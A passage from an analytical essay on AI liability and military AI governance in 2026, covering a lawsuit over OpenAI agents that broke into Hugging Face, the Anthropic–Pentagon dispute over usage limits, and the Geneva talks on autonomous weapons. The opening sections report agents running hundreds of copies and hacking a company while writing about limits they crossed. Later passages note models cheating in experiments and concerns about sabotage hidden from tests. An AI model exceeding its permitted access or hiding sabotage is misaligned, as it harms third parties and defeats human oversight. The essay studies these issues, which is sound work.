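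OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reply has some merit, since AISI, a government body whose purpose is safety, also ran tests with too little supervision and says that its set-up was common practice. But following common practice does not always amount to reasonable care. In 1932 an American appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tugs carried radios at the time.

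### Liability when nobody intended the crime

If 700 people had done what the agents did, prosecutors could have charged them with hacking. The main American law against hacking punishes people who intentionally access a computer without permission. The agents' reasoning looks a lot like intent, but a court can't convict them because they aren't legal persons. The people at OpenAI apparently had no such intent, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI acted without malice.

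Civil law offers more options, and the simplest is negligence. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* describes a separate suit by a nonprofit law group, which argues that OpenAI broke the law by failing to rein in agents it knew were out of control. A victim who claims negligence has to show that the company took too little care, which can be difficult when the evidence is in transcripts that only the company holds.

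Even a careful company can cause harm. Suppose that better containment would cost $1 million and would remove a 5% chance of a break-in that does $10 million of damage. The expected damage is

0.05 × $10 million = $500,000

so a court that weighs costs against risks might find it reasonable to skip the extra containment. If the break-in then happens, the victim bears the whole $10 million. Under strict liability the company would pay regardless of how careful it had been, just as a firm that blasts rock with dynamite usually has to pay for a neighbour's cracked walls.

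The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, argues for treating the training and use of the most advanced AI in this way. He adds that ordinary damages would still be too low, because the worst accidents could cost more than any company could pay. He therefore wants courts to award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophic. This idea is appealing in the Hugging Face case, where the known damage was so modest that compensation alone would hardly trouble a company of OpenAI's size. But it would be difficult to apply, because a jury would have to estimate how likely a far worse outcome had been, and experts disagree widely about that.

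Ayres and Balkin propose judging AI by objective standards of conduct, which would avoid the problem of intent. A court would ask whether a reasonable person in the agents' place would have broken into Hugging Face. If not, OpenAI would be liable. This test is easy to apply here, but harder where an agent does something no person could do, such as running 700 copies of itself.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose that the law impose duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents to refuse to break important laws, even when users order them to. This would let a court find that an agent had acted unlawfully without first identifying a human who intended it to. The agents in July could evidently recognise limits, because they wrote about the ones they were crossing, but this seldom stopped them.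 A fine or a prison sentence would not deter an agent whose run ends when its budget runs out, so enforcing the agent's duties would still require a penalty for the company that trained it.

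## Anthropic and the Pentagon: whether the maker may refuse a use

California wants OpenAI to answer for harm that its agents have already done. In 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, argued about whether a company that makes an AI system may tell an army in advance what not to do with it.

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Rita Lin, the judge in the Workday case, wrote the order.

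In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 a strategy from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into all the department's AI contracts. Rosen notes in *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures* that the strategy ranked the danger of moving too slowly above that of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

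On 24 February Hegseth gave Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, three days to agree. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. He was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential. Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. *The Pentagon Has Officially Blacklisted Anthropic. Here's Why* (Urwin, 2026) reports that the government had previously kept that label for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei.

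### What "lawful" leaves open

American law doesn't ban autonomous weapons. If it did, the two sides would have had less to argue about. The main rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, the weapon can select and engage targets by itself, even if an operator can override it. A Patriot missile system in automatic mode fits this definition.

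The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It gives no fixed measure of "appropriate" and doesn't require a person to approve each target. A commander who chooses the area, the time and the type of target may have exercised enough judgment before launch.

Most new autonomous weapons also need a senior review. Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before troops receive it. They check, among other things, that realistic tests support the design and that the weapon will operate only within the time and area its operators intended. Some defensive systems are exempt, such as those that protect a ship from incoming missiles under an operator's supervision,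 and the deputy secretary can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, one of the officials who must approve development.

A weapon that passes this review is permitted, even if it selects human targets by itself. Rosen points out that the directive is internal policy rather than statute, so the department can rewrite it. The 2023 version still appears to be in force. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) called for an update because people can't agree on what "autonomous weapons" covers. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved its own rules. If Congress passed them, a defence secretary could not simply drop them.

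The Pentagon was therefore asking Anthropic to accept a limit that the Pentagon itself could largely change. It also plans to use many more such systems. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). A memo of 30 November calls for it to begin operating by 1 October 2027 and describes its mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Congress has to authorise a new command, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress passed no law. People steer many unmanned systems by remote control, so it is not clear from the command's name how many of its drones will choose their own targets.

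### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two separate laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts.

| | San Francisco | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Risk the law covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system | Any person may "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work, as the majority reads the law |
| Ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by two votes to one |
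| Position in late 2026 | Struck down, with an appeal expected | In force, while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

Lin provisionally blocked the first designation in March. She wrote that if the Pentagon had real security concerns, it "could just stop using Claude", according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. Her best evidence was that on 4 March, a day after Hegseth had formally declared the company a risk, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here".

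In September Michael announced that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", the Washington Examiner reported in *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. Lin's ruling did not affect the second designation, which the appeals court in Washington upheld later that month. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought the law was aimed at deception and did not cover a contractor that openly enforces restrictions the government dislikes.

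On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the military and its contractors are not allowed to use Claude in the department's systems.

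### The case against a vendor's veto

Americans can vote out a president, and Congress can cut a weapon's funding, but nobody elected Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Katsas agreed that weighing the risks was a job for the president and the defence secretary. The objection to a company veto doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are wise. Another company might refuse to let its model help defend an ally that the company's owner dislikes.

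Michael's strongest evidence came from a meeting in December 2025 where, by his account, Anthropic's leaders said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. Lin read this as an offer of flexibility, but for an officer facing incoming missiles, it would mean calling a company in San Francisco for permission. Writing for a think tank close to the administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to this kind of uncertainty.

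Yet Thayer also accepts that a company may decline the government's business. Anthropic had offered to help the department move to another supplier, and everyone in Lin's case agreed that the department was free to do so. A seller who states its conditions in advance and lets the buyer walk away has not vetoed a military operation. Anthropic's refusal came closer to a veto than usual because, as Urwin reports, Claude was then the only model cleared for classified work. That is a better reason for an army to have more than one supplier than to blacklist the one that refused, since Henderson expected any replacement to face the same choice between agreeing and being treated as a national security threat.

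The appeal to democracy is also weaker where the elected legislature has not decided the question. Congress has passed no general law on when a machine may select human targets, so one unelected company and a few appointed officials were negotiating the question in private.

### The case for refusing

Anthropic gave different reasons for its two limits. It called mass surveillance of Americans a violation of fundamental rights, and Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. On weapons, Anthropic mainly argued that today's models are not "reliable enough to be used in fully autonomous weapons", and Amodei told Michael that the proposals came from knowing how these particular models fail.

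If a later model passed good enough tests, Anthropic could no longer cite unreliability as a reason to refuse. Test results would not sway someone who thinks no machine should ever decide to kill a person, a view that diplomats have debated in Geneva. Anthropic's position isn't purely technical, though, because the company also told Lin's court that giving up its limits would contradict its "deeply held values".

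Good enough tests would be demanding. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that a model mistakes a civilian for a fighter less than once in 1,000 cases. If the true rate were exactly one in 1,000, the chance of getting through *n* independent tests without a mistake would be 0.999ⁿ. This falls to 5% at

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 3,000

So the army needs about 3,000 realistic tests without a mistake. Anthropic can't patch Claude like ordinary software. It has to train a new model, and much of the testing would then have to start again.

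The department tests each version before using it, and it knows more about battlefields than Anthropic does. But according to Huamani (2026), in *Judge*, government lawyers told Lin in July that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the department can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. They meant that Anthropic could hide sabotage in a model. A saboteur would design a flaw to escape tests, whereas ordinary errors aren't designed to escape them, so weak tests for sabotage might still be decent tests of accuracy. Even so, a buyer that says it can't properly inspect a system is in a weak position to dismiss its maker's warning that the system will pick the wrong people.

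### Is Claude like a rifle?

A rifle is a tool in Harari's sense. The manufacturer is responsible if the barrel bursts, and the soldier and his officers are responsible for whom he shoots. If Claude is a tool too, Anthropic should supply a sound product and let the buyer decide how to use it.

Lin's findings make Claude look much like a rifle once the military has it. Anthropic can't alter the delivered model, shut it down or see what soldiers ask it. It could not have enforced its two limits, which existed only as promises in a contract. The majority in Washington emphasised that, before delivery, Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that restrictions built into Claude had already stopped it more than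 once from doing what government users asked. Lin describes one such incident at a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

These accounts fit together, because the maker influences the system early and the buyer controls it later. They fit less well with the Pentagon's two positions. Hegseth wanted the buyer alone to decide what Claude is for, as with a rifle. The legal case for the designation was that the maker's choices still affect what Claude does in the field, and Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly", as quoted in Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). But if Anthropic's training can make an operation fail, it can also make one kill the wrong people, and a maker with that much influence shares responsibility for the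 result.

Suppose an army builds a model into a drone and orders it to attack armed men near a border road. The drone kills two shepherds carrying sticks. The officers who chose the road and approved the weapon are responsible for those choices. If a soldier with a rifle had mistaken the sticks for guns, the mistake would have been the soldier's own. Here it came from the model's training, so some of the responsibility for judging who is a target has moved from the soldier to the company that trained the model and the officials who tested it.

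The company's share of the blame depends partly on what it told the buyer. Matthias argued that an operating manual passes control from manufacturer to owner, and an army that ignores a clear warning takes on most of the blame. But a warning isn't always enough. A mechanic who writes "brakes unsafe" on the bill and hands the keys to a driver who is about to collect schoolchildren has still done something wrong.

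Courts would probably not hold the company liable. After the USS Vincennes shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, victims' families sued the US government and companies that had helped build the ship's combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. A company whose model kills shepherds in a war might be partly to blame and never have to pay, so it can act on its responsibility mainly when it decides whether to supply the model.

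The same reasoning shows a weakness in Anthropic's limit, which covered fully autonomous weapons but allowed Claude to work inside Maven, the targeting system that US forces used in Iran, where a person formally approves each strike. If a model is too unreliable to select human targets alone, it is also too unreliable to select them for a reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each. Anthropic could not see how the military was using Claude, so it could not tell how carefully anyone checked.

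OpenAI made an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. It accepted the "any lawful purposes" clause, according to Rosen, but reportedly negotiated a ban on using its models to direct fully autonomous weapons. The full contract is not public. OpenAI says that its models run only in the cloud, that its own security-cleared staff are involved, and that it keeps "full discretion" over its safety measures. If so, the Pentagon accepted a supplier that keeps more control over its models than Anthropic had over the copies of Claude it delivered. OpenAI would also be more likely to notice misuse, so it would have less excuse for missing it.

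## The Geneva talks: whether a machine may be given the decision to kill

Anthropic's limits applied only to its own customers, so rules for every army have to come from governments. In 2013, governments agreed to discuss such rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause needless suffering or can't be aimed at soldiers alone. The treaty has separate protocols on mines, blinding lasers and other weapons. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

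In 2023 the members told a Group of Governmental Experts, in practice made up of their own delegations, to formulate "elements of an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature". Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reproduces this mandate. The mandate's wording let governments that want a treaty work on the same document as governments that don't. Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept revising a draft known as the rolling text. The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the Dutch foreign minister announced the consensus a day later, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

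### Which weapons the text covers

Paragraph 25 of the report characterises a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" in a way that kills, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". The legal scholar Aurel Sari examines this wording in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

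Much depends on the word "capable". Shortly before the adoption, according to a United Nations transcript, in den Bosch told delegates that the group understood the paragraph to concern what a system can do, regardless of its purpose or main function. A Patriot battery therefore seems to count even while its crew is authorising every shot, because it also has an automatic mode. A Kargu-2 counts if it can attack by itself, whether or not its operator ever lets it. This avoids the problem that arose in Libya, where nobody could tell by looking at a drone whether somebody was controlling it.

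Paragraph 25 appears to exclude weapons that choose only within a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch explained this as a group the attackers have themselves determined, such as a particular formation of vehicles. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, describes a US Army missile designed to release six smaller munitions, each of which could search for an armoured vehicle and attack it. If an officer sees twenty tanks on a road and fires this missile at them, she has chosen the group, so the paragraph seems not to cover the missile. If she instead tells a drone to attack any tank it finds in a valley over the next six hours, she has named only a category, and the drone is covered. A machine picks the individual tank in both cases, but only in the first did a person know that the tanks were there.

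Sari's main criticism concerns what counts as part of a "system". Earlier drafts covered only components that were "functionally integrated" with a weapon, while the adopted wording requires only that they operate together. In den Bosch told delegates that the two meant much the same, but Sari doubts it. In a modern network, one sensor may spot a target, a program elsewhere may check it, and the nearest launcher may fire. The combination can change from one attack to the next. Read literally, the adopted wording could cover equipment that is neither a weapon nor part of one, because it might contribute to an attack.

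The wording may also be too narrow, because its main sentence sets no minimum for what the human has to know or do. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds has intervened, so the text might not cover a process like the one officers described for Lavender.

### What "human judgement and control" asks for

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December draft, called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" so that the use and effects of these weapons comply with international law. According to the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), Pakistan's delegation had explained a few months earlier that judgement means answering questions such as whether a target is lawful and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive, while control means being able to act on the answer, for example by starting an attack, stopping it or changing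 its target.

The December draft listed measures that states should take:

- Keep the weapon under a responsible chain of command, with a human assessing the legal obligations.
- Make sure the people responsible can adequately anticipate and control its effects, by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- Prevent the weapon from significantly changing its own mission without human intervention.
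- Make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself.
- Confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects.

Nothing on this list requires a person to approve each target. An officer defending a harbour could set her drones to attack incoming missiles within five kilometres, for two hours and at most ten times, and then watch. The "context-appropriate" standard allows her more freedom at sea than in a city. It is close to the Pentagon's "appropriate levels of human judgment". It is also close to the idea behind meaningful human control, which is that people can exercise control through a system's design and limits as well as at the moment of firing.

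In the final week, delegations removed much of the detail. Hankyoreh 21 compared the adopted report with the June 2026 draft. The table combines the findings of that comparison with the December text and the chair's account.

| Matter | Earlier drafts | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment" |
| Weapons with effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of war requires | Ban on using them | No such clause |
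| Changes a weapon makes to its own mission | Human intervention required for significant changes | No such clause |
| Number of attacks a weapon may make by itself | Limit required | No such clause |
| Knowledge of how the weapon works | Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable (June 2026) | None of these four terms; people must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
| Making or buying weapons that nobody could use lawfully | States to refrain | No such clause |

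Portugal and Pakistan opposed the change in word order because "control" by itself could mean control without human involvement. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty had also urged states to attach "human" to both words. Hankyoreh 21 attributes the change to the United States and others.

Delegations gave legal reasons for most of the other deletions. Israel's delegation argued that the law of war requires a reasonable effort before an attack to assess the expected harm using the information available, not foresight of everything a weapon will do. The US delegation thought the clause on unforeseeable effects duplicated another one. Austria's delegation found these objections hard to understand, since the clause had long been in the draft unchallenged and, in Austria's view, only restated existing law.

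Türkiye argued that nobody can realistically demand absolute predictability from a system that learns. Pakistan replied that nobody was demanding it. Pakistan has the stronger argument, because an army can know that about ten strikes in 500 will go wrong without knowing which ten.

In den Bosch himself removed the clause on making and buying. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some governments rejected "shall" as treaty language, and that "should" might weaken existing duties.

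Delegations disagree about how much is left. At a preparatory meeting the following week, Brazil regretted the loss of reliability, predictability and traceability but still called the report a firm foundation. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) takes a similar view. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that the references to control and judgment set no standard beyond existing law and don't require constant human control. If most governments read them that way, the passage on human control places no new obligations on armies, though it may help lawyers explain to engineers what existing law requires.

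### Two years to draft, and no promise of a treaty

The CCW's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the report. During the meeting, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) warned that states had to act at once to preserve meaningful human control over the use of force. On 21 November the members agreed to start developing international rules. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026), experts have two years to draw up the text, but governments left open whether it will be legally binding.

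The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. At the preparatory meeting, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegate had praised the September report and asked for several more years of work on how existing law applies, with subgroups for legal and technical questions. The delegate also suggested that states voluntarily tell each other how they implement the law.

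Russia's delegate told the same meeting that existing law covers weapons that use AI. He saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. He accepted that human control is important, but wanted each state to choose its form. He also argued that these weapons could reduce the harm war does.

On the other side, 42 states declared in September 2025 that they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text. A year later, Automated Decision Research counted more than 70 that supported this. Austria's delegate thought another round of discussion alone would not resolve the issues left open in the final week. Brazil wanted a new, legally binding protocol.

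Singapore's delegate gave the best argument for patience. He said that a treaty may be the gold standard, but that it would hardly be effective if the states that build these weapons stayed out of it. After consensus in the CCW had produced only modest limits on landmines, other governments negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW in 1997, which the United States, Russia and China never joined. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons could also leave the CCW to get stricter rules, but those rules probably wouldn't bind the armies most likely to use the weapons.

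The November decision gives the treaty's supporters a date and a drafting task, and it lets the United States and Russia refuse any binding result in 2028.

### The Red Cross's line between people and objects

The ICRC wants a binding treaty with two rules that the report lacks, which it sets out in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The first would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The second would allow other autonomous weapons to target only objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, warships and military radars.

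The second rule exists because some objects change status. A military radar is always a military object, but a civilian bus becomes a lawful target while it is carrying troops and stops being one when it goes back to carrying civilian passengers. A weapon that has learned to recognise the bus may not detect this change.

Soldiers can change status even faster, since they become protected the moment they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which an autonomous weapon aimed at people would not create a significant risk of attacking someone protected in this way. It adds that police forces and criminals could acquire such weapons.

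Among weapons already in use, the two rules would allow the Harpy to attack air-defence radars and the Patriot to intercept missiles. They would forbid using a Kargu-2 to hunt soldiers by itself, as well as what Ukrainian investigators say happened in Zaporizhzhia, since a propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature. The rules are workable because they depend on what the weapon looks for, not on whether it "really" decides.

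A ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons would not protect everyone from being killed by a machine. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank also kills the crew, and no human will have considered them individually. The ban therefore makes more sense as a way to prevent mistakes than as a way to respect people, although the ICRC defends it on both grounds. Twelve days after the November decision, the ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called for the ban again.

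### Does being killed by a machine violate dignity?

The Congressional Research Service's *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a briefing for the US Congress, sorts objections to these weapons into three kinds: their risks outweigh their benefits, they may break the law of war, and it is wrong for machines to make "discretionary" decisions to kill. Better engineering could address the first two, but the third would still apply to a weapon that never made a mistake.

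Its best-known version appeals to human dignity. The philosopher Peter Asaro, in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), argues that killing somebody lawfully requires a human to consider whether the killing is justified. He compares this with due process in court, where the accused is entitled to a person's judgement and not only to the correct verdict. Human Rights Watch similarly argues that machines can't understand the value of a life because they aren't alive, and that their algorithms "reduce people to data points". In an earlier joint appeal, described in *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems*, the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president called machines targeting humans a moral line that nobody should cross.

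The usual reply is that soldiers have never shown this kind of respect to the people they kill in war. A gunner firing at a map reference 20 kilometres away doesn't know who the soldiers there are, or consider whether any of them in particular deserves to die. If an autonomous weapon violates their dignity, so does a howitzer, yet the law of war permits howitzers, and few supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want to outlaw howitzers too.

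A defender of the dignity argument can answer that the gunner attacks a place because someone has judged that there is a reason to shell it, and the soldiers die because they are there. An anti-personnel drone attacks people because they resemble a type. That does seem worse, just as a police search of everyone on a street who looks foreign is more insulting than a search of everyone on the street.

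But with this answer, the objection is no longer specifically about machines. According to the officers, Lavender also marked men because they resembled a type, and a human approved each of them. If the wrong lies in reducing people to data points, a hurried human approval doesn't remove it. And a sniper who watches a man for an hour before shooting him has given him the attention Asaro asks for. So the dignity argument supports a rule against killing by profile better than it supports a rule against killing by machine.

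### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser put the objection differently in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015). They first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so a machine that follows rules will sometimes get hard cases wrong. They then suppose that the machine gets every case right. Even then, they argue, the target's being a combatant in a just war would not be the machine's reason for killing, since it can't act on moral reasons.

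To show that a soldier's motives matter, Purves, Jenkins and Strawser imagine a man who hates an ethnic group and joins the army to kill its members. He fights in a just war, obeys every rule and shoots only lawful targets. Most people would still object to sending him if a better-motivated soldier were available. They compare autonomous weapons to a second soldier, a sociopath who feels nothing about the people he kills. They treat this as one reason against such weapons, which other reasons could outweigh.

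The example of the bigot is persuasive, but perhaps for the wrong reason. He has a vile motive, and people suspect that he will eventually break the rules. A weapon has no such motive, and neither does a bullet. Nobody complains that bullets fail to act for the right reasons, because the shooter's reasons are the ones that count.

Whether the same is true of an autonomous weapon depends on how much it decides. The officer's reasons explain nearly everything the harbour drones do, because she wants to stop missiles and the drones attack missiles. If a weapon chose among plans, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face, its commander's reasons would explain why she launched it but not why it attacked a particular village, and somebody's reasons ought to explain that choice. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser's objection therefore grows stronger as a weapon becomes more of an agent, and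 is weak against most weapons in use today.

The law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari asks how that duty applies when a machine selects the target. An officer who has never seen the target can only verify it in advance, by checking that whatever her weapon is likely to find in that area at that hour will be military.

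### Killing becomes easier

The third objection, raised in the joint appeal by the UN and the ICRC, is that autonomous weapons could lower the threshold for conflict by making fighting seem less risky to soldiers and civilians. A government that expects few of its soldiers to die has less to explain to voters. In August 2026 the two organisations renewed their call and said the risks had intensified, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*.

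As it stands, this argument would also count against body armour, field hospitals and long-range missiles, which make war less dangerous for the side that has them. No one thinks an army should give up its field hospitals to make its government less willing to go to war. If a war is just, protecting the soldiers who fight it is good.

However, autonomy removes one restraint that armour leaves in place, the need for many people to cooperate. A general who wants to massacre a town needs soldiers willing to do it, and some may refuse, desert or tell others. In the dice experiments, people refused instructions to cheat far more often than language models did. Cheating for a few cents is very different from killing, and an army could build refusals into its weapons. But the general, or somebody who answers to him, could also remove them.

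### Arkin's case for machines

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin built his argument on the fact that soldiers do not always refuse when they should. In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), he cites a US Army survey of troops in Iraq. About one in ten reported having mistreated civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. Arkin thinks machines could eventually do better. He argues that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait until somebody has fired, and that it doesn't act out of fear, anger or revenge. It also wouldn't disregard new information that contradicted an earlier judgment, as the crew of the USS Vincennes seem to have done.

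Arkin designed a component called an ethical governor to put this into practice. It works on the weapon's proposed attack just before firing:

1. It checks the attack against every prohibition that programmers have derived from the law of war and the army's own orders. A single violation blocks the attack.
2. It checks whether the mission's orders positively require the attack. If they don't, the weapon holds its fire.
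3. It estimates the harm to civilians and looks for a weapon or a moment that would cause less. If the harm is still excessive, it blocks the attack.

The default is therefore not to shoot. Arkin doesn't claim that anyone can build a good enough version yet, and he has supported a moratorium until somebody can.

The governor can apply a rule only to what the weapon has recognised. Hankyoreh 21 gives the example of a system trained to identify fighters with rifles, which may in fact have learned to detect people holding something long and thin. If so, it would attack a civilian with an umbrella or a man on crutches. A rule against attacking the wounded would not protect the man on crutches if the software had already classed him as armed.

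Supporters of a ban sometimes treat this as a permanent limit, which is rash given how quickly machine vision has improved. No army has published a record like the one Waymo has for its cars, yet supporters of the weapons sometimes write as if the improvement had already reached the battlefield.

Even if Arkin is right about each attack, making killing easier can cancel the benefit by leading to more attacks. If autonomy cuts mistaken deaths from four per 100 attacks to one, an army that makes more than four times as many attacks will still kill more people by mistake. The deleted limit on the number of attacks would have helped prevent this, which is one reason it deserved a better defence than it got.

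Arkin's argument also shows that an absolute ban could lead to avoidable deaths. If a weapon one day spared surrendering soldiers more reliably than frightened nineteen-year-olds do, then requiring a human to make the decision would mean that some people died whom the weapon would have spared. Anyone who accepts Asaro's argument has to accept those deaths. The ICRC's case depends less on accepting them, since most of its working paper concerns risks that better weapons might reduce.

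### Weapons that select, people who answer

In paragraph 25, governments accept that a weapon can select a target with no human operator intervening, which is part of Harari's description of AI, at least in the thin sense of agency. On responsibility, they follow the rule that Bryson and other defenders of the tool view insist on. Under the December 2025 draft, the law of war imposes obligations on states and people, "not on machines", and states and individuals remain responsible "since responsibility and accountability cannot be transferred to machines". CCW members had already agreed to nearly the same words about accountability in their 11 guiding principles of 2019. Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), a statement by a coalition campaigning for a treaty, welcomed the draft's sentence in March, and in den Bosch listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the contents of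 the adopted report.

The two halves are consistent, because a weapon can select targets without being a moral agent. Governments could agree on both without settling what an agent is, as courts did in cases about chatbots and credit scores.

The phrase "cannot be transferred" is ambiguous, however. It could be an instruction not to escape responsibility by blaming the machine. That instruction is sound, and it would have ruled out a defence like the one Air Canada made about its chatbot. The phrase could also be a description, meaning that some person will always be responsible. A conference's agreement doesn't make that true, and Sparrow denied it in the case of his robot aircraft.

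The December sentence is also narrower than it first appears, because it makes states and people responsible "for their decisions with regard to" the weapons. Suppose an officer sends a drone into a valley to attack armed men, and it kills the man on crutches. She has to answer for her decision to launch it, but she did not decide to kill him. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) warns that users of such weapons probably won't know who or what the weapons will strike, or when and where.

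The deleted ban on weapons with unforeseeable effects would have made her responsible for his death if she couldn't anticipate and limit what the drone would do, because launching it would already have been wrong. Without that clause, her lawyer can argue that she followed orders, the drone had passed its tests, and nobody could have foreseen the crutches. Israel's delegation would answer, correctly, that existing law already obliges her to make a reasonable assessment before she attacks, but her judges would still have to work out what is reasonable for a weapon whose workings she may not be able to explain. Moon A-young of the South Korean peace group PEACEMOMO, who watched the final session, told Hankyoreh 21 that dropping traceability had weakened the basis for finding out what went wrong after an accident.

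The state may not owe the man's family compensation either. It owes compensation when its forces break the law of war, but an honest and reasonable mistake about a target usually doesn't break that law. The family could therefore end up with no guilty officer and no compensation, even under a text stating that responsibility stays with human beings.

The combination is logically consistent but much harder to maintain in an army. It works for the harbour drones because the officer's limits determine almost everything they can do. It works less well as weapons select more of their own targets, unless the people using them are required to know correspondingly more about what the weapons will select. The December and June drafts contained several such requirements, which were later removed, and the experts now have two years to restore them.
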